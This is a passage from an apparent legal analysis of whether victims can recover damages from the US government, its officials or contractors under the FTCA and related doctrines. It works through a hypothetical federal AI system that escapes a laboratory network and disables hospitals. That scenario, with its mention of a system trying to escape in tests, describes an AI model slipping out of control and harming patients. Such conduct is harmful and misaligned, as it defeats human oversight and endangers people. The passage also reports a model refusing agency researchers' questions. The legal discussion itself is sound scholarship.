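The two years normally start when the claimant knows, or ought to know, of the injury and its cause. The Ohio families would know immediately that a hospital's systems had failed, but if the project was secret, they might not learn for years that a federal AI system was responsible. A court could give them more time, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wong* (2015) that judges may extend the FTCA's deadlines when fairness requires it.

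The families must also identify a negligent federal employee. The Act's definition of a federal agency excludes contractors, so the United States is not liable for mistakes by a contractor's staff. LSU Law describes a suit over an infant's neurological problems, which the family blamed on roof sealant. The court ruled that the claims against the government failed, either because a contractor was responsible or because of the discretionary function exception. The AI system is not a federal employee either, so its own conduct does not make the United States liable.

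This is a serious obstacle in the hospital case, because a contractor runs the laboratory. The families would need to show, for example, that an Energy Department official was supposed to check the network before each test and did not. The department keeps federal staff at its laboratories to oversee contractors, so such an official probably exists. But if only the contractor's engineers were careless, the claim against the United States fails, even in version A.

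### The two-step test

The FTCA's most important exception covers claims based on a "discretionary function or duty". It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused" (U.S. Code, *§ 2680. Exceptions*), so a claimant can't avoid it by showing that the official chose badly. The text does not define a discretionary function, and Cass (1987), in a study for a federal advisory body, found that the wording did little to settle the exception's scope.

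The Supreme Court first interpreted the exception after one of the worst industrial accidents in American history. In April 1947, a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate fertilizer caught fire and exploded in the harbor at Texas City, Texas, killing more than 500 people. The fertilizer came from a federal program to help feed occupied countries after the war. The victims argued that officials had been careless about how plants bagged and labelled it and had not properly investigated whether it could explode.

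In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Court rejected the claims by four votes to three. It held that officials had made the decisions at a planning level, and that the exception also protected subordinates who carried out the plan. Peterson and Van Der Weide note that the Court believed Congress had kept immunity for acts "of a governmental nature or function".

The Court soon retreated from that idea. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tugboat ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark, and the Court allowed the owners of the damaged cargo to sue. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, it had to take care. The government had not relied on the discretionary function exception, so the Court did not decide how much the exception would have protected it.

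The modern test comes from *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A two-month-old baby, Kevan Berkovitz, caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that its own rules required. A court now asks two questions:

1. Did the official have a choice? If a federal statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribed what to do, there was no discretion to protect.
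2. If so, was it the kind of choice that the exception exists to shield, meaning one based on social, economic or political policy?

The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the Berkovitz suit to continue because, if the rules required the data, the agency had no discretion to issue a license without it.

*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second step much easier for the government. Thomas Gaubert was the largest shareholder of a Texas savings bank. Federal regulators had its managers replaced and then took part in its daily business, even mediating salary disputes. The bank failed, and he sued for $100 million. He argued that running a bank takes commercial skill and has little to do with public policy, but the Court ruled against him.

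Peterson and Van Der Weide identify two changes that the Court made. It adopted a strong presumption that when a regulation gives an official a choice, the choice involves the same policies as the regulation. It also told judges to look at the nature of the action instead of the official's state of mind, and to ask whether the action was "susceptible to policy analysis". Careless driving, for example, would still fall outside the exception, because an official on government business chooses how fast to drive, but that isn't a policy choice.

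### How lower courts use the test

Sisk uses a death at Olympic National Park in Washington State to show that courts will accept a policy that government lawyers thought of afterwards. A 370-pound mountain goat had threatened hikers there for four years, and a park official had warned in writing that somebody would eventually get hurt. In 2010 the goat gored Robert Boardman and stood over him while he bled to death. When his widow sued, park officials explained that visitors liked to see mountain goats, but the park classified the goats as an invasive species, and its manual allowed staff to kill them if they endangered the public. The appeals court still dismissed the suit, because the decision to leave the goat alone could have rested on policy.

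Peterson and Van Der Weide took up the subject after losing a case of this kind. They represented a soldier who caught HIV from an Army blood transfusion and passed it to his wife and daughter. The Army admitted that it had not considered the special problems of screening blood in a military setting, but the court held that blood screening was susceptible to policy analysis.

Bruno gives less dramatic examples, such as where to put a mailbox and when to mop a station floor. Sitnikov (2026), in *From Waiver to Shield*, finds the same thing with broken sidewalks on federal land. Courts sometimes reject the government's excuses. An appeals court did so when the Army failed to clear snow and ice at a housing complex and said it was encouraging residents to help themselves.

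Stephen Nelson, whose figures Bruno reports, found that the government won 76.3% of disputes over the exception between *Gaubert* and the end of 2007, up from 69.9% before *Gaubert*. That increase is smaller than the criticism of *Gaubert* might suggest. In Sisk's newer count, the government won 69 of 78 cases, or 88%, but the rise from 76% is a trend only if both men sampled similar cases. A claimant who has to fight about the exception will probably lose, though these figures don't measure how often people succeed under the FTCA as a whole, since agencies pay many claims without ever raising the exception.

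### *Martin* and the question it left open

The Supreme Court had a chance to narrow the exception in *Martin v. United States* (2025). In 2017, an FBI team with a warrant for a different house broke down the door of Curtrina Martin's home near Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and handcuffed her partner while her seven-year-old son hid under his covers. The lead agent said his GPS device had directed him to the wrong address, but he threw it away before the family's lawyers could examine it.

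The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that the agent's preparations for the raid were discretionary. It dismissed the remaining claims under its own theory that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause overrides state tort law when a federal officer is furthering federal policy and reasonably complying with federal law.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Supremacy Clause theory because Congress had accepted liability under state law in the FTCA. A federal AI laboratory in Georgia can therefore no longer escape a suit by arguing that its research served federal policy. Congress amended the Act in 1974, after an earlier series of mistaken raids, to allow suits over assault, false arrest and certain other intentional wrongs by law enforcement officers. The Court agreed with the government, however, that claimants who use this amendment must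 still overcome the discretionary function exception.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether raiding the wrong house is a discretionary function. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes her opinion as suggesting a narrower exception than the Court had allowed. The case went back to the Eleventh Circuit, where the family has filed further briefs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Martin v. United States*.

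The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025) criticizes the Court for leaving two disagreements among the appeals courts unresolved. Nine circuits, including the Eleventh, protect an action that could in theory have involved policy. Only the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, requires a real connection to the policy behind the agency's rules. The courts also disagree about unconstitutional acts. Most hold that an official has no discretion to violate the Constitution, but the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits can still apply the exception.

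The government had argued for a broader exception in *Martin*. According to Jaicomo and Bidwell, who represented the family, it claimed that the exception "mirrors" qualified immunity, which protects individual officials unless the law they broke was already clearly established. A similar defense for the government would be very strong in cases about new technology, because there can be no earlier ruling about a kind of accident that has never happened. The Court did not adopt the argument.

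*Federal Tort Claims Act* presents *Martin*'s close attention to the wording of the statute as grounds for some hope, but a later ruling shows that such attention doesn't always help claimants. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that nobody can sue the Postal Service for intentionally withholding mail, as Cato Institute's *Supreme Court Ruling Tightens “Double Lock” on Government Accountability* (2026) reports. The ruling concerned a different exception, which covers the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail, words a reader could easily have taken to mean accidents.

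### The ignored directive and the deliberate choice

Version A of the hospital case resembles *Berkovitz* because the binding directive left nobody any discretion to keep the AI system connected. Much would depend on the directive's wording. If it said "no connection to any outside network", the families would probably pass the first step. If it said "appropriate isolation", the government would argue that someone had to judge what was appropriate, and that this involved weighing cost and research needs against safety. The directive must also have told federal employees to do something, such as inspect the connections, because otherwise only the contractor broke it.

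If the Ohio families won on the exception, they would still have to prove negligence under state law at trial. Breaking an internal federal rule is not automatically negligent. The judge would ask whether a private company testing a similar system would owe the hospitals' patients a duty of care, and whether leaving the system connected breached that duty. The directive would be good evidence that people at the laboratory knew of the danger. The families have a decent case in version A if they can overcome the contractor problem.

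In version B the plaintiffs would almost certainly lose. Officials had a choice about the connection and weighed speed against safety, which is very close to a textbook policy judgment, especially if they wanted speed because of a foreign rival. Even the Third Circuit's stricter test would not help the plaintiffs, because the officials did consider policy.

Many real accidents would fall between the two versions. Suppose officials meant to isolate the system, but an Energy Department technician entered the wrong network setting. The families would compare this to careless driving. They could also cite older cases in which people recovered damages after federal engineers built a faulty canal or used too much dynamite. The government would reply that configuring a test network is susceptible to policy analysis. It might win in the Eleventh Circuit, which protected an agent who went to the wrong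 house, so the outcome would depend on where the families sued.

The test also gives agencies worried about liability an incentive to write vague safety guidance instead of firm rules. The United States is potentially liable in version A because of the directive, and the laboratory in version B is safer from lawsuits because nobody wrote one. A Justice Department lawyer whom Bruno cites describes the exception similarly, saying that claims survive mainly where an agency broke its own rules, completely ignored an obvious hazard, or employed a careless driver. The FTCA does not reward agencies for writing firm rules, though they have other reasons to do so, especially preventing accidents.

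### *Allen v. United States*

Between 1951 and 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about a hundred nuclear devices in the open air in Nevada. Wind carried the fallout over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and deaths, and Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of their claims as a sample.

In 1984 he found the government liable in ten of them. He accepted that the decision to test nuclear weapons was discretionary and beyond his review, but he did not extend this to how officials protected people nearby. He found that they had failed to measure the fallout properly, warn residents, or teach them simple precautions that would have reduced their exposure. He saw these as failures in carrying out a safety program the government had already adopted.

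The Tenth Circuit reversed him in 1987. Congress had left safety at the tests to the commission, and the commission had left much of it to officials at the site. They had plans for monitoring and public information, and the court found no specific instruction that they had disobeyed. It conceded that the plans could probably have been better but held that this was not enough for liability. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the result reluctantly. He observed that, for the federal government, the old rule that the king can do no wrong survived in all but trivial matters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. (Congress later created a compensation program for people exposed to the tests.)

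*Allen* came before *Berkovitz* and *Gaubert*, but neither would have changed the outcome for the claimants. Without a specific instruction, they would have failed at the first step, and the second step later became harder. Peterson and Van Der Weide list soldiers and civilians among the other people exposed to atomic radiation who recovered nothing.

This is the closest precedent for a risky government AI project. A federal agency was developing a technology that it considered vital to national security. It knew the technology was dangerous and exposed outsiders to the danger without their consent. It also controlled most of the information about the risk. Officials had to decide how much to tell the public, and more warning might have increased opposition to the tests. A government that wanted to build AGI before its rivals would face very similar choices.

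The two situations also differ, mostly in ways that favor AI's victims. It is hard to prove that fallout caused a particular leukemia, because people also get the disease without exposure, whereas network records could show quite clearly why a hospital's computers stopped. But proof of causation did not decide the appeal in *Allen*. Under the Tenth Circuit's reasoning, the families would lose in version B however good the records were, but the same reasoning would help them in version A, because they can point to the specific instruction that was missing in Nevada.

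### No strict liability and no punitive damages

The strict liability that Weil wants for AI is not available against the United States under *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Air Force planes on a training flight had caused a sonic boom over North Carolina, and a couple said it damaged their property. They couldn't show that anyone had planned or flown the mission negligently, so they argued that making sonic booms was dangerous enough for strict liability under state law. The Supreme Court rejected this six to two. The FTCA covers a "negligent or wrongful act or omission", and the majority held that causing harm without fault is neither negligent nor wrongful. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart thought that "wrongful" was broad enough to include very dangerous activities.

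The decision applies whatever state law says. If Ohio's courts added AI development to the short list of activities that carry strict liability, a private laboratory would have to pay for every escape that hurt someone in Ohio. A federal laboratory that took reasonable care would still pay nothing, even though the Act provides for liability in the same manner as a private person. Only Congress can change this, by amending the FTCA or by writing strict liability into a separate waiver.

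Section 2674 of Title 28 forbids punitive damages against the United States, so Weil's other main tool is also unavailable. In his clinical trial example, a federal agency would owe each participant at most the $100,000 for actual harm and none of the $20 million for the risk of catastrophe. This would remove 99.5% of the financial pressure Weil wants to create. There would also be no jury to consider the risk.

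Weil's extra damages would probably be unavailable under the FTCA, even if a lawyer argued that they aren't punitive because they put a price on risk instead of punishing anyone. *Molzof v. United States* (1992) gives that argument some support. The Court held that the ban on punitive damages covers only damages meant to punish, and it allowed a brain-damaged veteran to claim future medical costs even though the government was already providing him with free care. But Molzof was seeking compensation for his own injuries. Weil's award would make the government pay for a catastrophe that did not happen, and the government consents under the FTCA only to damages for injury, death and loss of property.

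Compensation for the Ohio victims in version A could still be large. Ohio's constitution forbids limits on damages for wrongful death, and the hospitals could also claim for their own losses. A court would not award more on the grounds that the escaped system could have disabled a thousand hospitals instead of a few.

### Injuries abroad

The Ontario victims cannot use the Act because it excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". For years, some courts allowed claims over injuries abroad if the careless decision was made in the United States, reasoning that the claim arose where the decision was made. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a suit by a Mexican doctor whom men working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration had abducted and taken to Texas. The Court held that the exception bars every claim based on an injury suffered abroad,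 wherever the wrongful act occurred.

The victim's nationality is irrelevant. A Canadian who died in an Ohio hospital would count as an Ohio victim, but an American who died in Ontario would not. If half of the $2 billion in losses fell in Ontario, the United States would not be liable under the FTCA for that $1 billion in version A, however badly its officials had behaved and even if the laboratory had ignored a directive.

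The foreign-country exception matters for technology that crosses borders, such as the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the federal government runs and anyone in the world with a receiver can use for free. In 1992 the Air Force entered the wrong position for one satellite, and receivers gave locations more than 300 meters off. In *A Technological Dream Turned Legal Nightmare*, Ehrhart (2000) imagined a Belgian pilot who relied on GPS during such an error to land in fog at a German airport and hit the control tower. He thought the exception would probably not stop a lawsuit in the United States, but after *Sosa* it would.

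Ehrhart foresaw this liability and wanted Congress to exempt GPS from the FTCA, because claims from all over the world might ruin a service that the United States provided for free. The same worry might apply to a free medical AI system that a government offered to foreign hospitals. It is less persuasive for the Ontario hospitals, which never chose to use the system that disabled them.

People injured abroad have a few alternatives. Ehrhart mentions the Foreign Claims Act, which lets them ask the agency for compensation but not sue. That statute concerns harm connected with the American armed forces, so it wouldn't cover an Energy Department laboratory. Canada's government could also raise the matter directly with the US government.

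### War and military service

The Act also excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war", and courts do not require a formal declaration of war. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with a highly automated air-defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Four years later, in *Koohi v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit barred the relatives' suit under this exception, though Congress had not declared war on Iran.

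A laboratory test in peacetime is not combat, so this exception would not bar the Ohio families' claims. It might if the military had released the same system against an enemy during a conflict and the system had then spread to Ohio. The government would argue that the deaths arose from combatant activities, and *Koohi* suggests that hitting the wrong target doesn't defeat that argument.

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that members of the armed forces cannot use the FTCA to sue for injuries that arise from their service, a limit that does not appear in the text of the Act. Wright-Patterson, an Air Force base near Dayton, Ohio, has its own hospital. If the AI system disabled that hospital and a civilian one nearby, a civilian patient's family could sue in version A, but the family of an airman being treated on the base probably could not.

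The Army can pay some claims through an administrative process even where the FTCA's discretionary function exclusion would bar a lawsuit. Under Army regulations in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, that exclusion "does not apply to a noncombat activity claim", a category that traditionally covers activities such as weapons practice and field exercises. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. An Army AI test that got out of control might qualify, although nobody has established this. The Army itself decides what to pay, so the victim is asking the institution that caused the harm for compensation.

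### Should courts second-guess policy?

Supporters of the discretionary function exception say it keeps judges out of politics. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that Congress wanted to stop courts from "second-guessing" policy decisions through tort suits. Elected officials must trade safety against cost, speed and other things voters disagree about. A judge asking what a reasonable person would have done has no good way to decide whether a faster weapons program is worth a slightly higher risk of accidents. If voters dislike the choice, they can remove the people who made it, which they can't do with a federal judge.

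Liability might also lead officials to choose what reduces the government's exposure to damages over what is best for the public (Congressional Research Service, 2019). For instance, a laboratory might avoid a useful safety experiment because it could go wrong.

This second argument conflicts with Weil's view that officials hardly respond to liability, so one can't consistently use both to keep victims out of court. If Weil is right, lawsuits are unlikely to make officials too cautious, and the exception mostly just denies people compensation. If liability does influence officials, as the exception's supporters believe, removing some of the immunity could make them more careful.

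Critics mostly accept that real policy decisions deserve protection, but they object that courts also protect decisions in which nobody considered policy. Sisk notes that the exception's text covers claims "based upon" the exercise of a discretionary function. A decision cannot be based on a judgment that nobody made, and a court then has no policy to second-guess. He adds that in other disputes with agencies, courts judge an action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers produce later. Peterson and Van Der Weide would limit the exception to officials who had authority to make policy and actually considered it.

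The usual objection to Sisk's reform is that it would turn every accident into an inquiry into what officials were thinking, which *Gaubert* avoids by looking only at the type of decision. Sisk denies that his approach would require judges to pry into private deliberations. Even if he is right, the reform could produce a lot of defensive paperwork, because a laboratory could attach a page about national priorities to each risky decision and claim the exception. But that would at least force someone to think about the risk before taking it, which the present rule does not do.

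In the hospital case, Sisk's reform would matter most for claims over the technician's wrong network setting, which nobody chose for policy reasons. It would not help the families in version B, where officials did weigh speed against safety.

Bruno goes further and wants Congress to abolish the exception. He argues that it is mostly unnecessary, because claimants would still have to prove negligence and most of the claims it now blocks would fail at trial anyway. He wants to save the few good claims it blocks. He gives little weight to the argument that the exception saves public money, since Congress could also save money by refusing to pay its former employees' pensions. To limit the government's exposure, he would bar claims for purely financial losses. The families could still sue over the deaths, but businesses that only lost income because the hospitals closed could not.

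Under Bruno's rule, version B would go to trial, and the judge would decide whether connecting the system was a reasonable risk, the same question courts would ask about a private laboratory. The question is harder to answer for a government, because the main benefit might be staying ahead of a rival state and much of the evidence might be secret. The case for keeping judges out is therefore strongest when officials openly made a difficult choice, and very weak when someone neglected a goat or mistyped a network setting. The current test protects the government in nearly all of these situations.

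## Suing officials and contractors instead of the government

The FTCA leaves the Ohio families with an uncertain claim and the Ontario families with none, so their lawyers would look at whether they could sue the officials who approved or supervised the test, or the contractor that ran it. The government's sovereign immunity does not automatically cover either of them, but Congress has barred most claims against officials. Congress has given contractors much less protection, and the Supreme Court twice refused to expand it in 2026.

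### Why officials rarely pay

In the early United States, officials had to pay damages for their own mistakes, even in wartime. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a naval captain, George Little, pay the owner of a Danish ship he had seized. Little had followed orders from the Secretary of the Navy, but the Court held him liable because those orders went further than Congress had allowed. Justice Clarence Thomas described the case in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), which was about a military contractor.

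Congress ended this for ordinary torts in 1988. Earlier that year, in *Westfall v. Erwin*, the Supreme Court had let a warehouse worker at an Army depot sue his supervisors over burns from a toxic chemical, unless they had been exercising discretion. Congress responded with a statute that lawyers call the Westfall Act. It works like this:

1. An injured person sues a federal employee for a tort at work.
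2. The attorney general certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of the job.
3. The United States takes the employee's place as defendant, and the case moves to a federal court if it began in a state one.
4. The claim continues under the FTCA, with all its exceptions.

A judge can review the attorney general's certificate that an official was acting within the scope of his job, but that scope is broad. An Energy Department official who carelessly left the AI system connected was still doing his job, even in version A, where he violated a directive.

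The substitution can end a claim. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), parents sued an Army doctor over brain damage their child suffered at birth in a military hospital in Italy. The United States replaced the doctor as the defendant, then relied on the FTCA's exception for claims arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held that the parents could not sue the doctor instead. An Ontario family that sued an Energy Department official would lose in the same way, and so would an Ohio family in version B, where the discretionary function exception protects the government.

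The Westfall Act still allows people to sue federal employees personally for violating the Constitution or a federal statute that authorizes such suits. Congress has passed no such statute for AI accidents.

### Constitutional claims against federal officials

A constitutional claim against federal officials also needs a legal basis, which the Supreme Court supplied in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971). Narcotics agents had entered Webster Bivens's home without a warrant and handcuffed him in front of his family. No statute let him sue them for damages, but the Court held that the Constitution implied a right to do so. By 1980 it had approved two more such claims, one by a woman a congressman had fired because of her sex and one over a prisoner's death after poor medical care.

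It has approved no others since. Jaicomo and Bidwell describe how the Court narrowed the doctrine until, in 2017, it told judges to ask whether a case presents a "new context" and, if so, whether any special factors make it better to leave the matter to Congress. *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made this test very hard to pass. Robert Boule said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground at the inn he ran on the Canadian border. His complaint was much like Bivens's, but the Court rejected it because Congress might be better placed to decide on remedies where border security is at stake. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), a federal prisoner said guards had beaten him repeatedly. The Court rejected his claim in a short unsigned opinion, without a dissent.

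An accident at a secret AI laboratory would be a new context, and national security would give judges a reason to hesitate. The families' more basic problem is that carelessness that kills people is normally a tort, not a violation of the Constitution.

*Bivens* would be more relevant if officials deliberately used an AI system against someone, for example to search his files without a warrant. But the officials could also claim qualified immunity. Jaicomo and Bidwell cite a 2023 appeals court decision that protected prison officials who had censored emails, because the earlier precedent was about paper mail. By that reasoning, the first person whose rights an AI agent violates will have trouble finding a precedent that is close enough.

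### Orders to stop

Courts can still order officials to obey the law. *Ex parte Young* (1908) began when railway shareholders challenged Minnesota's limits on fares and freight charges. The Supreme Court let a federal judge bar the state's attorney general, Edward Young, from enforcing them. In theory, an official who enforces an unconstitutional law is not acting for the state, so the state's immunity does not protect him. This is a fiction, since the order is meant to stop the state. The Court limited its reach in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), holding that a judge could not use such an order to make Illinois pay welfare benefits it had wrongly withheld.

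For federal agencies, Congress made a similar arrangement in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Since 1976 it has waived immunity for suits seeking "relief other than money damages". A hospital could therefore ask a judge to make the Energy Department disconnect its AI system. To succeed, it would have to get past several obstacles:

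- It must know about the project and show that it will probably suffer harm in future. One past accident is usually not enough.
- A judge can force an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that environmental groups could not use the Act to make federal land managers do a generally better job of keeping off-road vehicles out of wilderness in Utah. The directive in version A is specific enough, but the government would argue that it was an internal instruction outsiders cannot enforce.
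- Courts give military needs great weight. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar exercises to protect whales, because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm.

An order like this is more useful before an accident than after one. It could prevent a second attack on the hospitals, but it would give no money to the families of the thirty patients who died.

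### Contractors who did as they were told

The contractor is a much better target. Its basic defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Company* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the river washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm, as expected. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. A contractor loses this protection if the government had no power to authorize the work, or if the contractor went beyond what the government authorized.

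Contractors had tried to turn this into a right not to stand trial. GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, for the federal government. Detainees had to clean the common areas without pay or face sanctions as severe as 72 hours in solitary confinement, and they earned $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal sued on their behalf. GEO argued that the government had authorized these policies, but the trial judge found that nothing in the contract required them. GEO appealed at once, arguing that it shared the government's immunity and so could not be put on trial.

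The U.S. Supreme Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on 25 February 2026 that *Yearsley* gives contractors an ordinary defense rather than an immunity. All nine justices agreed on the result, and the United States had sided with Menocal on the point. Justice Elena Kagan explained that an immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, while *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when it acted lawfully. A contractor that loses its *Yearsley* defense before trial therefore has to wait until the case is over to appeal.

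Whether a contractor can appeal before trial affects how long victims wait and how much pressure the contractor feels to settle. Menocal sued soon after his detention in 2014. The judge rejected GEO's defense in 2022, and the case then went more than three years without a trial while the parties disputed whether GEO could appeal immediately. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, expect the decision to change how contractors budget and price risk on federal work. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result for different reasons, thought immediate appeals were not needed to keep contractors from becoming too timid.

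### The helicopter and the air conditioner

The second main defense concerns products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed during a training exercise and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state tort law in such a case if three things are true:

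1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design is a discretionary function, so a jury should not be able to second-guess the government's choice by holding the manufacturer liable for it. Without the third condition, a manufacturer might keep quiet about a danger to protect its contract.

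*Boyle* does not displace a state rule when the contractor can comply with both the rule and its contract. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not specify how to build it. The manufacturer can fulfill that contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

*Hencely* tested how far this defense protects contractors. In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor Corporation at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The Army had screened him and knew of his Taliban past, but it wanted contractors to hire local people. Fluor was supposed to escort him whenever he was away from his work site, but it lost track of him for nearly an hour. It also let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build a bomb. He blew himself up near a Veterans Day race,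 killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army's investigators found Fluor primarily responsible.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. A federal appeals court threw the case out, holding that state tort law does not apply to combat operations under military command, even where the contractor broke the military's own rules. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, on 22 April 2026. Thomas wrote that the government had required Fluor to hire Afghans but had not required it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. In the Court's view, Fluor was like the air-conditioner manufacturer.

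Alito argued in dissent that Fluor was likely to defend itself by blaming the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, which might mean searching sensitive files and cross-examining commanders. A jury might then still end up judging military policy. The same objection would apply to AI laboratories, since a contractor in the hospital case would probably blame the Energy Department. Thomas answered that Congress can stop such suits if it wants to.

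Congress has done this before. Thomas's example, which is close to the hospital case, is a statute protecting contractors who carried out US atomic weapons tests. It requires people to bring claims over radiation exposure under the FTCA, and the people downwind of the Nevada tests lost their FTCA claims. If Congress passed the same statute for AI laboratories, the contractor would no longer be a defendant in the hospital case.

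Until then, the strict liability and punitive damages that Weil proposes might be available against the company running a federal laboratory, even though the FTCA rules out both against the United States. In *Hencely*, the Court said that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a statute provides otherwise. But a state must not single out federal contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made workers' compensation easier to win, but only for federal contractors' employees at a nuclear site.

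### The laboratory's contractor in the hospital case

In version A, the contractor ignored a binding directive to isolate the AI system. *Yearsley* does not protect the contractor, because it exceeded its authority, and under *Hencely* the families can sue it for negligence. They no longer have to find a careless federal employee, and they can ask for a jury. The Ontario families can also sue, because the FTCA's foreign-country exception covers only claims against the United States. A judge might have to apply Ontario law to their claims, but Thomas pointed out that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law.

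The outcome in Version B depends on exactly what the officials decided. If they ordered the contractor to use a live connection and it did only that, *Yearsley* protects the contractor. *Boyle* might protect it too if it supplied the AI system to the government's specification, unless it had seen the system try to escape in earlier tests and did not tell the government. The discretionary function exception would also protect the United States, so the families would recover nothing.

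Orders are rarely that complete, though. Officials might choose a live connection but say nothing about who should watch the network traffic, or how quickly staff should be able to shut the system down. If the system attacked the hospitals overnight while nobody at the laboratory was watching, the families could challenge the lack of a night shift rather than the connection. The contractor could have added a night shift without disobeying anyone. This is probably the families' best argument in version B, and it should work better the vaguer the federal instructions were, even though vague instructions protect the government under the FTCA.

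In a middle case, the contractor proposed the live connection and an official approved it. That approval may be enough for a defense, because the Court in *Hencely* wrote of conduct the government "neither ordered nor authorized". The families would then ask how much the official knew when he signed.

Winning against the contractor does not guarantee payment. If the contractor is a public university, a court must first decide whether state immunity protects it. Several national laboratories are run by operators that companies or universities set up solely to hold the contract, and such an operator may have far less than $2 billion. The Energy Department normally reimburses its contractors for legal judgments unless their managers committed serious misconduct, and this is separate from its indemnity for nuclear accidents. In many cases, the families would therefore receive public money that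 they could not have obtained by suing the government directly.

### Companies acting under compulsion

A government can also order a company to work for it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require businesses to put government orders ahead of those from other customers. Under Section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This is more generous than *Yearsley*, under which a contractor loses the defense if the authorization was invalid.

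Courts have mostly dealt with this shield in business disputes. Eastern Air Lines sued the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War. In 1976, an appeals court accepted that the military's demands for priority, even informal ones, could excuse the delay. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the same war, later asked the government to repay what they had spent settling with veterans. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused because section 707 gives companies a defense but no right to reimbursement. It is less certain how well the shield protects companies against claims by injured third parties.

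AI companies came close to testing the Defense Production Act in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make the company drop these limits, and to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

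The Pentagon carried out only the second threat, on 3 March, using two different statutes. In August a California court found that the designation under one statute was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court granted the company a permanent injunction. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute does not require an adversary or any hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that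 it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during a live operation. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision.

So no court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act lets the government order a company to remove a safeguard. If the government had issued the order, Anthropic had obeyed, and the altered model had then injured people, Anthropic would have relied on section 707. The government would have argued that the order was a policy choice protected by the discretionary function exception. If both defenses had succeeded, the victims could not have recovered damages from either. The order might also have been secret, which would have made the victims' position even worse.

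### When the evidence is secret

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case if disclosing it would endanger national security. The modern rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing three civilians on board. Their widows sued under the FTCA and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to produce.

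The Supreme Court sided with the government and set out a procedure. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, but should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show the danger. The justices ruled without reading the report, and the widows settled. Decades later, a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described missing heat shields and other errors but contained little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court turned them down in 2005.

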